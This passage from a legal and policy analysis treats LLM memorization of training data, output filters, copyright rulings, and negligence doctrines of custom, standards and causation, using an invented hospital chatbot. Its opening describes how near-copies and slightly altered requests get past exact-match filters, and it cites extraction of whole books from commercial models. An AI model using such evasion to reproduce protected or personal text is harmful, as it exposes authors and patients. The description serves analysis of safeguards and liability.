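A filter that looks for exact matches lets near-copies through. Ippolito and colleagues found that when their model was blocked from copying a passage exactly, it often changed the punctuation, misspelled a word or swapped "and" for "&", then continued the original. Copilot did the same with some heavily repeated text, even with its filter on. When the researchers counted near-copies as well as exact ones, the number of passages they considered memorized as much as doubled. Users can often get past such a filter deliberately by asking for the text in a slightly altered form.

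A filter with looser matching would catch more near-copies but would also block more harmless answers. For patients' notes, content matters more than wording, so a hospital would do better to block any answer that combines a patient's name with a diagnosis.

The index creates a risk of its own because it has to contain the protected text or an encoding of it. A Bloom filter holds no readable text, but anyone who obtained a copy could check guesses against it. The hospital therefore has to guard its index as carefully as the notes. For books, the index may be another copy that an author can complain about, and the courts in the leading American cases have not yet ruled on that.

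A refusal can also reveal information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) defines a privacy side channel as a case where someone learns much more about the training data by probing the software around a model than by probing the model alone, and memorization filters are one of its main examples. If a chatbot completes most sentences about a patient but refuses one, the refusal suggests that this sentence is in the notes it was trained on. Copilot's rule for email addresses avoids the problem by treating every address alike. A similar rule for phone numbers would stop a hospital's chatbot from giving out the number of its own pharmacy, unless the hospital made an exception for its published numbers.

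A filter protects only the product that contains it. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filter, so the developer can't count the filter as a precaution against what people do with the downloaded model.

### Filters in court

In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and later asked for an order requiring the company to keep its existing safeguards, which they called guardrails. The two sides settled that request between them, and in January 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved their *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Its main terms are these:

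- Anthropic keeps its guardrails on current products and applies consistent ones to new models.
- It may change them, as long as the changes do not materially reduce how well they work.
- If the publishers report in writing that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate promptly. It must then say when and how it will fix the problem, or say plainly that it won't.
- The court can enforce the agreement.

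Universal told *Music Business Worldwide* that the agreement was "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims". But the agreement disclaims any admission of fault and leaves open whether Anthropic may train on lyrics, so it does not establish what reasonable care requires. Its terms are still a useful model for an auditor, particularly the one on changes, because a company can't show that a new filter works as well as the old one unless it has measured both.

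The agreement did not end the dispute over what Claude produces. In March 2025 the court dismissed claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement, because the publishers had not shown that any user had obtained lyrics, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers amended their complaint, and in October the court let them proceed. Loeb & Loeb report that the court accepted as plausible that Anthropic profits when customers pay to request lyrics.

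Filters mattered more directly in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the June 2025 ruling that training on books was fair use. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. But users could reach the models only through software that filtered prompts and answers. Alsup compared this filtering to the limits on how much of a book Google Books shows one reader. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

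Judge Alsup did not have to test how well the filter worked, because the authors suing Anthropic never alleged that it had failed. He also left aside any copies of books that Anthropic might have made for the filter itself, since neither side had raised them. Within a few months of his ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded in *From Books to Bots* (2025) that developers should filter and monitor outputs, because the absence of infringing outputs was central to the ruling. This is sensible advice for an American copyright defense, but it would not have helped OpenAI in Munich, where the court treated memorization in the model as copying in its own right. A filter built for novels also does not protect people whose phone numbers are in the training data.

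Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta had relied on further training, which it called "mitigations", to stop its Llama models from reproducing text. Even with prompts designed to force copying, Meta's expert never got more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to copying. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

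Those tests extracted little text, but they do not show how much the mitigations contributed to that result. Every model tested already had them, and the models may never have memorized much of these particular books. In experiments that Lemley and Cooper describe, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so the ruling is poor evidence that no book can be extracted from Meta's models.

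### Changing how the model behaves

One advantage of refusal training over a filter is that its effects remain in the weights when someone downloads the model. But that person can train the model further, which can bring the memorized text back. Ahmed and colleagues' tests of four commercial systems also showed that refusals vary a great deal.

*Unlearning* adjusts a model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never trained on a particular text. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) groups it with methods that generally need expensive retraining or make the model less useful. A developer that relies on unlearning should run the same extraction tests before and after, on both the targeted text and other text. Failure to extract the targeted text afterward would be only weak evidence that it is gone from the model.

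El Zein and colleagues' method leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small extra layer just before the step where the model computes probabilities for the next token. While training this layer, they add random noise to what passes through it and penalize it for passing on too much detail. The idea is that general knowledge of language survives this restriction better than the exact wording of a novel.

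They tested overlapping 100-token windows from several books on Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. The table shows how many windows the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing exactly. They also tested an ordinary layer with the same training, because adding any layer might disturb memorized text.

| Book | Original model | With an ordinary extra layer | With the bottleneck |
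|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1,264 | 698 | 163 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 262 | 129 | 126 |

The bottleneck removed 93% of the extractable windows from *Animal Farm* but only a third of those from *Crime and Punishment*. It did hardly better than the ordinary layer on *The Goblet of Fire*. Developers would have to test the bottleneck on their own data before claiming any particular benefit.

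The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 64.0% to 59.8%, and the model took 9.7% longer to write each token. A second model, Qwen3 8B, lost almost no accuracy and slowed down by 9.0%. Training the layer took about eight hours, on reasoning exercises unrelated to the books. The method therefore doesn't require the original training data or a list of texts to suppress, which would suit a hospital that has downloaded another company's model. The researchers tested books, not personal details, and acknowledge that the memorized text is still in the weights. Anyone who has the files could remove the extra layer.

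### When a developer cannot retrain

The case for a filter is strongest when a developer runs the model on its own servers and knows of specific text that leaks. Blocking one identified note takes almost no effort, so even a modest risk justifies it. To block the woman's phone number, the developer would have to ask her for it, and she may reasonably want to know who else will see it.

A filter for all the hospital's notes costs more but is still worth it under plausible figures. In the invented example used earlier, deduplication and canary tests left a 2% chance of a leak that would cost patients $5 million. If a filter costs $20,000 and halves that chance, it saves $50,000 in expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. Suppose that adding a bottleneck layer would then cost $100,000 in slower and less accurate answers and cut the remaining chance from 1% to 0.6%. It would save only $20,000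 in expected harm, so the hospital could decline it, unless the notes were so sensitive that a leak would cost more than $25 million.

A developer that could easily retrain its model has a weaker excuse for relying on output filters and other measures after training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand notes takes far less computing than training the original model, so a hospital that learns its model has memorized a diagnosis can filter the note that day and then retrain without it. The company that built the original model usually cannot retrain it to remove one person's details, so a court would probably accept a well-tested filter instead.

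A developer that plans to publish its weights has no such fallback. It must clean the data and test the model before release, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. A hospital that offers a downloaded model to the public takes on the job of filtering its output, and should count the answers the filter blocks. If that number jumps after an update, the new version is probably reproducing more of the notes, and some may be getting past the filter in altered form.

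## How customary practice forms in a young industry

A hospital choosing a match length for its chatbot's filter can use the Hand formula to compare costs and risks, but it will probably start by asking what other hospitals and developers do. An industry's usual practice is its *custom*. In a negligence case, the defendant can use custom as evidence that it did what others do, and the plaintiff can use it as evidence that the defendant did less. Custom is hard to establish for language models because most of the practices are less than ten years old and few developers describe theirs in detail.

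### Two tugs without working radios

The leading American case on custom arose from a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia, and the gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tugs that had left the same afternoon, each with three loaded barges, had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater the day before the gale. Three of their captains testified, and the trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded in *The T.J. Hooper* that they had turned in because of weather reports that the government broadcast by radio twice a day.

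The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but the sets belonged to the captains and barely worked. The one on the *Montrose* was homemade. Both captains admitted they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the reports. The case therefore depended on whether the tugs' owner should have supplied working radios. The owner said it had no such duty, and the only radio statute applied to steamers carrying at least fifty people.

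Coxe ruled against the owner because he thought it was customary for tugs to have radios. A tug captain had testified that 90% of the tugs on the coast had them, which Coxe thought amounted "almost to a universal practice". The owner appealed to the Second Circuit. In *The T. J. Hooper*, written fifteen years before the barge formula, Hand (1932) upheld the result for a different reason. He found that there was "no custom at all" on radios (reprinted in Whitney's *Case brief*, a handout for economics students). Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others left the matter to their crews.

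Hand added that a settled custom would not have decided the case anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have the last word on what care requires, and some precautions are so important that an entire industry's neglect is no excuse. A reliable radio cost little and protected the barges. Some owners or captains had thought one necessary, and for Hand that was enough to show that the rest were too slack. (The barges were in poor condition too, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half the value of each lost barge.)

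In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, Epstein (1992) called Hand's opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law". According to Hemel's draft article *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), Epstein reviewed the trial record and concluded that Hand had the facts wrong, since at least 90% of the tugs had radios. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner reached the same conclusion.

Coxe's opinion supports a more charitable reading. The 90% figure came from one captain, whose employer equipped all its seagoing tugs, and Coxe noted that many of the other radios belonged to the captains. Coxe counted tugs that carried a radio, while Hand counted owners who supplied one, so both counts can be right. The owner loses under either count, and neither judge had to overrule an established custom of sailing without radios, so Hand's famous sentence went further than his case required.

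A court that asks whether deduplication is customary will have the same difficulty. Most developers probably remove duplicate documents, but far fewer have said they do it to protect privacy.

### What custom proves

Under the modern rule, stated in Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, following a custom is evidence that a defendant was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

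Custom helped the plaintiff in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which a tenant was hurt when a glass shower door broke. For years, landlords in the area had been replacing ordinary glass with safety glass. New York's highest court held that jurors could consider this practice in deciding whether the landlord had been careless, but that they also had to find the practice itself reasonable.

Medical malpractice is the main exception. Pearson's *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* describes a nearly universal rule that doctors are not negligent if they show the skill and care of reputable, average doctors of the same school. Some states have since moved toward an ordinary test of reasonableness, but in most of those states custom still has great weight and often decides the case. Critics object that drug companies can influence what doctors customarily prescribe, and therefore what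 counts as careful under the law.

AI developers are unlikely to receive the same deference as doctors. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note that doctors, unlike AI engineers, belong to a licensed profession whose boards can discipline them. A hospital probably cannot apply the rule for doctors to its chatbot either, because giving the public access to a model trained on patients' notes, unlike choosing a drug, is not a medical judgment.

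### Why a whole industry can lag

Landes and Posner doubted that an industry would neglect a precaution worth taking. If a radio saves a tug's customers much more than it costs, they will pay extra for a tug that has one, and soon every tug will have one. Posner, by then a federal judge, wrote in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993) that this argument works when the people at risk are the industry's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but not when they are strangers.

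The woman whose number a chatbot gave out may never have used it, so she cannot put pressure on its developer by switching to another. The hospital's patients are customers, but they cannot compare how much different hospitals' models have memorized. The market therefore protects neither very well, and a court has little reason to assume customary precautions are good enough for them.

Hemel explains how an industry can lag even when everyone in it is rational. In his example, a tug without a radio has a 1% chance of an accident costing 1,000, so its expected loss is 10. A radio costs 7 and will cut the expected loss to either 1 or 9, which the owner considers equally likely. Buying the radio therefore costs 12 on average, 7 for the radio and 5 for the remaining accidents, while going without costs 10. A study costing 2 would reveal how well radios work. If an owner paid for the study and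 bought a radio only if it worked well, the average total cost would be 11, including accidents. A lone owner therefore skips both the study and the radio.

If there are 100 owners, the study is worth 1 to each of them on average, or 100 in all, and still costs only 2. But each owner would rather wait for someone else to pay for it, because the results are easy to copy. Precautions against memorization have the same problem. A careful test of a new filter would help every company that runs a chatbot, but only one of them would have to pay for it.

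Lawsuits can fill the gap, since a plaintiff claiming 1,000 has good reason to spend 2 on an expert. In the New York litigation over ChatGPT, experts sent hundreds of millions of prompts that probably no one would have paid for otherwise. But Hemel concedes that most cases settle before a court rules on any precaution, and much of the evidence in the New York litigation is secret.

He also accepts that his argument is weaker in an industry dominated by a few large firms, because each gains enough from a study to pay for it alone. This weakness applies to the companies that train the largest models, but not to the many hospitals and software firms that fine-tune them. On this reasoning, a court could expect Google to run its own memorization tests and a small clinic to know what Google has published.

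### What standards did in 107 cases

Lawyers use the word "standard" for several things, including custom, engineering specifications from industry bodies, government rules and a company's own policies. Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 reported American cases in which courts discussed such standards, many of them about machinery, vehicles and ladders. In these cases, complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and violating one was rarely enough by itself to prove carelessness.

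Their survey covers only reported decisions found through a set of keyword searches, and they do not present it as complete. They disclose that ChatGPT drafted the survey chapter from their case summaries and outline, and that they then revised the draft. At least one later footnote merges two cases cited earlier into one. The pattern is therefore more reliable than any individual citation, and it agrees with section 13.

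Courts cared about what a party wanted a standard to prove. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court in Michigan treated the electrical industry's safety code and the power company's own standards only as evidence of whether the company had been careful. The company's violation of a government permit counted for more. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness.

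A standard's date also affects what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a standard newer than the machine that caused the injury, because it helped show that a more stable design was feasible. By the same logic, a memorization standard published in 2028 could not by itself prove what a hospital knew in 2026, but it could help show that a precaution was feasible then.

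Courts have several reasons to keep the final decision on reasonable care for themselves. Standards often set only a minimum. Some address a different party. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), a case against a manufacturer, the court rejected an expert's use of workplace rules for employers. Other standards come from committees whose makeup is open to question. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, the court noted evidence about who sat on the committee behind a voluntary standard. Compliance helps a company more against punitive damages, which courts generally refuse to award against a defendant that met the relevant standards.

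Legislatures can give standards more force. A former Michigan statute protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions. Texas presumes that a vehicle maker is not liable if it met the federal safety standard, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) a Texas court let the plaintiffs rebut that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate.

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter negligence cases mainly through expert witnesses. Jurors cannot judge by themselves whether a developer's training settings were sensible, so an expert will use a published framework to explain what a competent developer would have done. The other side's expert will reply that the framework is voluntary or was written for a different kind of company. The judge must then decide whether the first expert has connected the framework to the facts well enough for the jury to hear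 the testimony. Where no standard fits exactly, some courts have let experts rely on an equivalent one. An expert in a memorization case might therefore borrow a standard from data security.

A party can win the argument over whether jurors hear about a standard and still lose the case. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, the judge let Tesla cite an industry standard that classifies levels of driving automation, but in August 2025 the jury ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

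### X-rays and seat belts

X-rays became standard medical practice partly because courts wanted them as evidence. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895, and most doctors at first thought them more a toy than a tool. They also feared that jurors would put too much faith in the pictures. Courts admitted them as early as 1897, provided that someone could authenticate and explain them. Soon surgeons were being told to X-ray every difficult case, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits.

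Memorization tests could follow the same course. Both sides in the copyright cases already present extraction tests to judges. A developer that expects such a case has good reason to test its model before release, so that it has its own results and not only what a plaintiff's expert finds years later. If enough developers do this, testing will become customary even if no regulator requires it.

Customary practice in car safety took much longer to form. Manufacturers argued that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, while injured people replied that the technology already existed. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court accepted the company's argument that it did not have to design cars for collisions. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law the same year, but it still took decades for a consensus to form and for courts to treat the resulting standards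 as a baseline.

Hurwitz and Lu think AI is unusual because governments and companies are writing standards before there is much experience of accidents. An early standard may therefore reflect very little practical learning, and that learning is the main reason to respect a custom. This is true of AI in general, but less so of memorization. The canary method dates from 2018, researchers had good evidence for deduplication by 2022, and GitHub has run its filter since 2022. The industry has had time to learn something about these precautions, even if it has written little of it down.

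### What developers publish

Few developers describe their precautions as fully as Reflection and the K2 Team do. The 2025 reports on Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 each mention deduplication in a sentence, without giving settings. According to OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5, the company filters its training data to reduce personal information. *A Strategic Zero Draft* (Wei and Jia, 2025), a proposal to the US standards agency NIST, describes deduplication as common in commercial models, with many variations.

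| Practice | Published by developers in 2025 and 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Full methods for K2 and Beam, a sentence each for Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Customary, with no agreed settings |
| Removing personal details | K2's web data and chat logs, a general statement for GPT-5 | Probably customary in a simple form |
| Memorization tests | Google's 50-token results for VaultGemma and other Gemma models | Available, and routine for Google's Gemma models |
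| Canary tests | Mostly research on small and medium-sized models | Available |
| Differential privacy | Google's VaultGemma, with one billion weights | Available for fine-tuning |
| Output filters | GitHub's and Microsoft's filters, and Anthropic's court-approved agreement on song lyrics | Customary for copied text in hosted products |

A practice is customary if an expert could truthfully testify that most companies in the defendant's position follow it. Deduplication meets that test, so a developer that skipped it would depart from custom in a way that increases risk, which is evidence of carelessness under section 13. But custom does not establish how similar two documents must be before a developer deletes one, or whether a developer should delete a passage that appears on twenty different pages. Developers have chosen those settings to improve their models and save computing time.

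The custom is relevant despite that motive. Some of the tug captains had bought their radios for themselves, and Hand described the sets as partly toys, but they still showed that a radio was cheap and useful at sea. Similarly, the routine use of deduplication shows that it is affordable.

Filters for copied text look customary among the companies that sell access to the largest models. OpenAI has one too, according to the New York court order about its logs. There is much less published evidence on filters for personal details. Copilot blocks email addresses, but that does not show how chatbots usually handle a stranger's phone number.

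Practices that are available but not yet customary still matter, because Hand expected tugs to carry radios before radios were in general use. A canary test resembles the radio because it costs little when a hospital plans for it, the method is well established, and some developers have used it. Differential privacy is a weaker candidate because it makes models noticeably less accurate.

A developer's silence about testing for memorization is weak evidence that it doesn't test, because companies leave details out of their reports to keep them from competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers. Suppose eight of twenty developers report testing and the other twelve say nothing. The share that actually test could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, so neither side in a lawsuit can show from the reports alone whether testing is the custom. A plaintiff also can't prove that a particular company never tested by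 pointing to a gap in its report. She would need the company's internal records, which she can usually demand once her case is under way.

Silence about industry practice does not help the developer either. A developer that wants to rely on custom has to show that the custom exists, and if its competitors have published nothing, it may have to find witnesses who know what those competitors do.

### How custom gets written down

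The most direct written rule on memorized output is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and was published in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to keep their models from reproducing protected training material in infringing ways, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

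The copyright measure covers models that a company supplies to others as well as its own products, but it does not specify a type of filter, a match length or a test. Anyone deciding what is proportionate still has to weigh costs against risks, much as Hand did. The measure also does not protect the woman with the phone number, because it covers only copyright.

An American court would probably treat the code as evidence at most. Hurwitz and Lu compare a firm that follows another country's similar rules to the defendant in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), who had treated a patient without a license. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not by itself prove careless treatment.

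The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries, has been working on guidance about personal details in language models. Its draft report cites the study in which extracting email signatures cost around $200, which makes it harder for a developer with European users to call extraction far-fetched.

In the United States, NIST's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, a supplement to its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, lists memorization among the privacy risks. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out a management system for AI that outside auditors can certify. Both documents mostly concern process, such as how a company identifies risks, tests its systems and records its decisions, so a company could be certified under the ISO standard even if its chatbot gives out home addresses.

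Wei and Jia want NIST to write a standard specifically for measuring and reducing memorization. They describe measuring it with completion tests, comparisons with text held back from training, and canaries. They expect the standard to give judges neutral technical guidance, not to replace the courts.

They also believe the science is mature enough for a standard, which is more convincing for measurement than for prevention. Researchers still disagree about how long a match must be, but a standard could require results at several lengths. A list of approved precautions would be riskier. Wei and Jia suggest that settings such as weight decay may naturally limit memorization, but Carlini and colleagues tested weight decay for *The Secret Sharer* and it did not stop memorization. If NIST had put weight decay on an official list, a developer could have claimed credit for a precaution that may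 not work.

For now, contracts describe custom more precisely than standards do. For example, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims only if they meet specific conditions, such as turning on Microsoft's filter. A customer that ignores these conditions loses the protection, and its opponent in a lawsuit could also point out that a major supplier thought them necessary.

Insurers can have the same effect. Those that cover data breaches often ask applicants whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because a customer had answered that question inaccurately, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Some insurers have so far preferred to avoid the risks of generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative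 AI from general liability policies, and an insurer that uses them has no need to tell its customers how to reduce the excluded risk.

### The precedent of data security

Data security went through similar stages about twenty years earlier. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began bringing cases over weak security in the early 2000s. Nearly all ended in settlements, which typically required the company to run a comprehensive security program and have an outside assessor review it every two years for twenty years. Each settlement bound only one company, but businesses could see from them together what the agency considered unreasonable. In 2015 the agency published a guide for businesses based on more than 50 of its cases. When the hotel company Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required, the court pointed partly to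 an earlier guide and to the agency's past complaints.

Written rules can still be too vague to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory whose patient data had leaked through file-sharing software. The order told the company to make its security reasonable without naming any specific thing it had to do or stop doing. Jurors can apply a word like "reasonable" after hearing evidence about one accident, but a company under an order needs to know in advance what would violate it.

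Ohio took a more specific approach in its 2018 Data Protection Act, which creates a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named set of practices. A company can defend itself against negligence claims over a data breach by showing that its written security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 standards and, for hospitals, the security rules under HIPAA. How extensive the program must be depends partly on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive its data is. The act expressly does not set a minimum standard, so a company that follows none of the frameworks is not automatically negligent. Utah passed a similar law in 2021.

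Ohio's law would probably do little to protect a hospital whose chatbot disclosed a diagnosis. The act defines a data breach as unauthorized access that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Someone who asks a public chatbot a question may not have gained unauthorized access to anything, and a leaked psychiatric note can humiliate a patient without exposing her to fraud. The frameworks on Ohio's list deal mainly with keeping intruders out, so a hospital could follow them closely and still fine-tune a model on unedited notes.

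A safe harbor for memorization would need its own list of practices, and that list would soon be out of date. A legislature writing one in 2022 might well have required developers to remove exact repeats of 50 tokens from the training data and to block exact copies in the output. By 2024, researchers had shown that text with small changes could get past both measures. Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor gives companies a year to comply when a listed framework changes. But the requirements cannot change until someone revises the framework, and plaintiffs bear the losses in the meantime.

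### Better tools and a company's own promises

Customary practice can reflect knowledge that no published study contains. Companies that run output filters for years learn which match lengths annoy users and which let too much memorized text through. A judge working from first principles would struggle to choose those lengths. A company's customary settings therefore deserve to be taken seriously if it can explain how it arrived at them, and less so if it copied them from someone else.

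Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that relying on custom also discourages better technology, an effect they describe as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for firms that copy conventional methods. If the hospital replaces its pattern-matching scanner with OpenAI's Surprise Masking and a diagnosis leaks anyway, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that the hospital abandoned the method everyone else uses. A hospital that had kept the old scanner could cite custom in its defense, even if the scanner missed more.

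Section 13 reduces this problem because a departure from custom counts against a defendant only if it increases risk. The hospital could run both methods on the same labeled sample of notes before switching and keep the results. If the new method missed fewer personal details, the hospital would have a good answer to the lawyer. But the test costs money that a hospital keeping the old scanner doesn't have to spend, so hospitals are still somewhat discouraged from switching. Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that courts rely on standards less rigidly than Parchomovsky and Stein feared, at least in negligence cases.

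A company's own policies can also count against it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts treat internal standards as relevant but not decisive, and that breaking one's own safety rule can be evidence of negligence when it increases risk. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a criminal case in Massachusetts, a truck without a working back-up alarm reversed into a police officer and killed him. The company's written policy required the alarms, and the state's highest court upheld the company's conviction.

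In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court let an expert testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting industry standards without testing whether it did. A developer that advertises a model as free of personal data without testing it for memorization could face similar testimony.

Merely adopting a policy does not usually create a new duty to outsiders. In a case over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, the plaintiffs argued that the seed company had taken on such a duty by committing itself to an industry policy, but the court disagreed. Hurwitz and Lu explain that plaintiffs generally have to show that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk.

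These rules tempt a company to write vague policies, or none at all. But a company without written policies has nothing to show a jury when it claims it was careful. If the hospital's policy is to delete any note that reappears in five tests, but it keeps one because a doctor had already removed the patient's name, it should record that reason at the time. Otherwise a patient's lawyer will present the exception as carelessness, and the staff who made the decision may have left before anyone asks them about it.

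## What a court or an auditor would need to see

Suppose a patient learns from a neighbor that the hospital's chatbot has described her psychiatric treatment. Her only evidence is a screenshot of one answer. To win a negligence claim, she has to show that the answer came from the model's training, that the hospital failed to take a particular precaution, and that this precaution would have prevented the leak. Nearly all the proof is on the hospital's computers, and some of it exists only if the hospital saved it before the leak.

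### Tracing the answer to the training data

The chatbot may have fetched the patient's note from a records system when the neighbor asked, in which case training did not cause the leak. A log can usually show whether this happened if it records which documents the system put in the prompt and which version of the model answered. The patient can also repeat the neighbor's question with document search turned off. But the hospital may have updated the model since, so her expert needs a saved copy of the version that answered the neighbor.

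The chatbot may also have guessed. If a fifth of the hospital's psychiatric patients have depression, a guess that she has it would be right one time in five. Suppose the chatbot also names her drug, which one in ten patients with depression takes, and her exact admission date, which a guess would get right one time in a thousand. The chance of guessing all three is one in 50,000.

An invented ten-digit phone number often belongs to somebody, so a real number in a chatbot's output doesn't prove memorization. An auditor would need to see that it belongs to the person the user asked about. Even with the right area code, about eight million numbers are possible, so a chatbot that pairs a woman's name with her own number almost certainly didn't guess it. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, lacks this evidence because chatbots gave out his number as a shop's.

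A hospital knows which notes it trained on, but a person whose details were collected from the web has to search for them in the developer's data. In the New York litigation, the publishers searched OpenAI's training data on company laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In November 2024 they lost programs and search results stored on one machine, which the publishers say OpenAI's engineers erased. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, says the newspaper had asked for a setup change that wiped the folders on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. The publishers now count 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land. A woman looking for one phone number could not afford such a search, but the developer could run it with the kind of software it already uses to find duplicates.

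### Finding the missing precaution

The patient can demand the hospital's records in *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In federal court, her complaint must first contain enough facts to make her claim plausible. She can use her screenshot, published research on memorization, and anything the hospital has said about its training. If the hospital has said nothing, she may have to allege that it skipped deduplication before she can find out whether it did.

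The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets jurors infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily wouldn't happen without it. In the classic case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. The doctrine fits a chatbot's leak of patient details poorly, because even a careful hospital's scanner misses some of those details in the training data. A patient who sues will therefore usually need the scanner's settings, its error rate and the list of documents it removed.

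### Would the precaution have prevented this leak?

Proving that a precaution was worth its cost doesn't prove that it would have helped this patient. If the chance of a leak is $r_1$ without the precaution and $r_2$ with it, the probability that the precaution would have prevented a leak that did happen is

$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{r_1}$$

This assumes the precaution never causes a leak itself. The patient needs a result above 50%, so the precaution must have cut the risk by more than half. Federal judges have used the same reasoning in cases about drugs and birth defects. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the federal appeals court in San Francisco required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

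Three of the invented precautions for the hospital, where a leak would cost $5 million, give different answers.

| Omitted precaution | Chance of a leak | Was it careless to omit it? | Chance it would have prevented the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication and canary tests | 10% to 2% | Yes | 80% |
| Output filter | 2% to 1% | Yes | 50% |
| Bottleneck layer | 1% to 0.6% | No | 40% |

The filter would have saved more than it cost. But a patient who relies only on these averages narrowly loses, because she must show that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the leak, and 50% is not enough. Her case is stronger if she can show that the chatbot repeated her note word for word, because a filter for exact matches would very probably have caught it. Some states compensate malpractice patients for a lost chance of recovery, but courts rarely extend that idea beyond medicine.

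### What the Pythia study measured

Measuring the leak rates requires comparing models trained in different ways. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, showed how a developer can get part of the answer without training a second model. They studied Pythia, an open model whose training data is public. The data combines 22 collections, and its makers repeated the ones they rated most highly, so the model saw some, such as Wikipedia, up to three times.

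The makers had also held back some documents at random. Because chance alone decided whether a Wikipedia article went into training, any systematic difference between the two groups must come from training on it with its extra weight. Wei and colleagues estimated that difference with

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is a memorization score for document $i$, and $D_i$ is 1 if the model trained on the document and 0 if the makers held it back. The average score of held-back documents is $\alpha$, the effect of the training decision is $\beta$, and $\epsilon_i$ covers everything else. The scores included the model's loss and whether it could reproduce the next ten tokens exactly after seeing the previous 40.

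The researchers scored up to 1,000 documents per collection on a version of the model with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents given extra weight in training scored about the same as the others, and the researchers concluded that the extra weight had not substantially increased memorization. The *Times* alleges that OpenAI gave its articles extra weight in training. On this evidence, that doesn't prove memorization by itself, though it might if OpenAI had repeated the articles hundreds of times.

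An average can also hide the documents that matter in court. If Pythia had completely memorized three documents in a thousand, the average would hardly change, but the owners of those three might be the ones who sued. Held-back documents can resemble text that stayed in the training data, which makes the measured effect too small. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this spillover but expect it to be slight.

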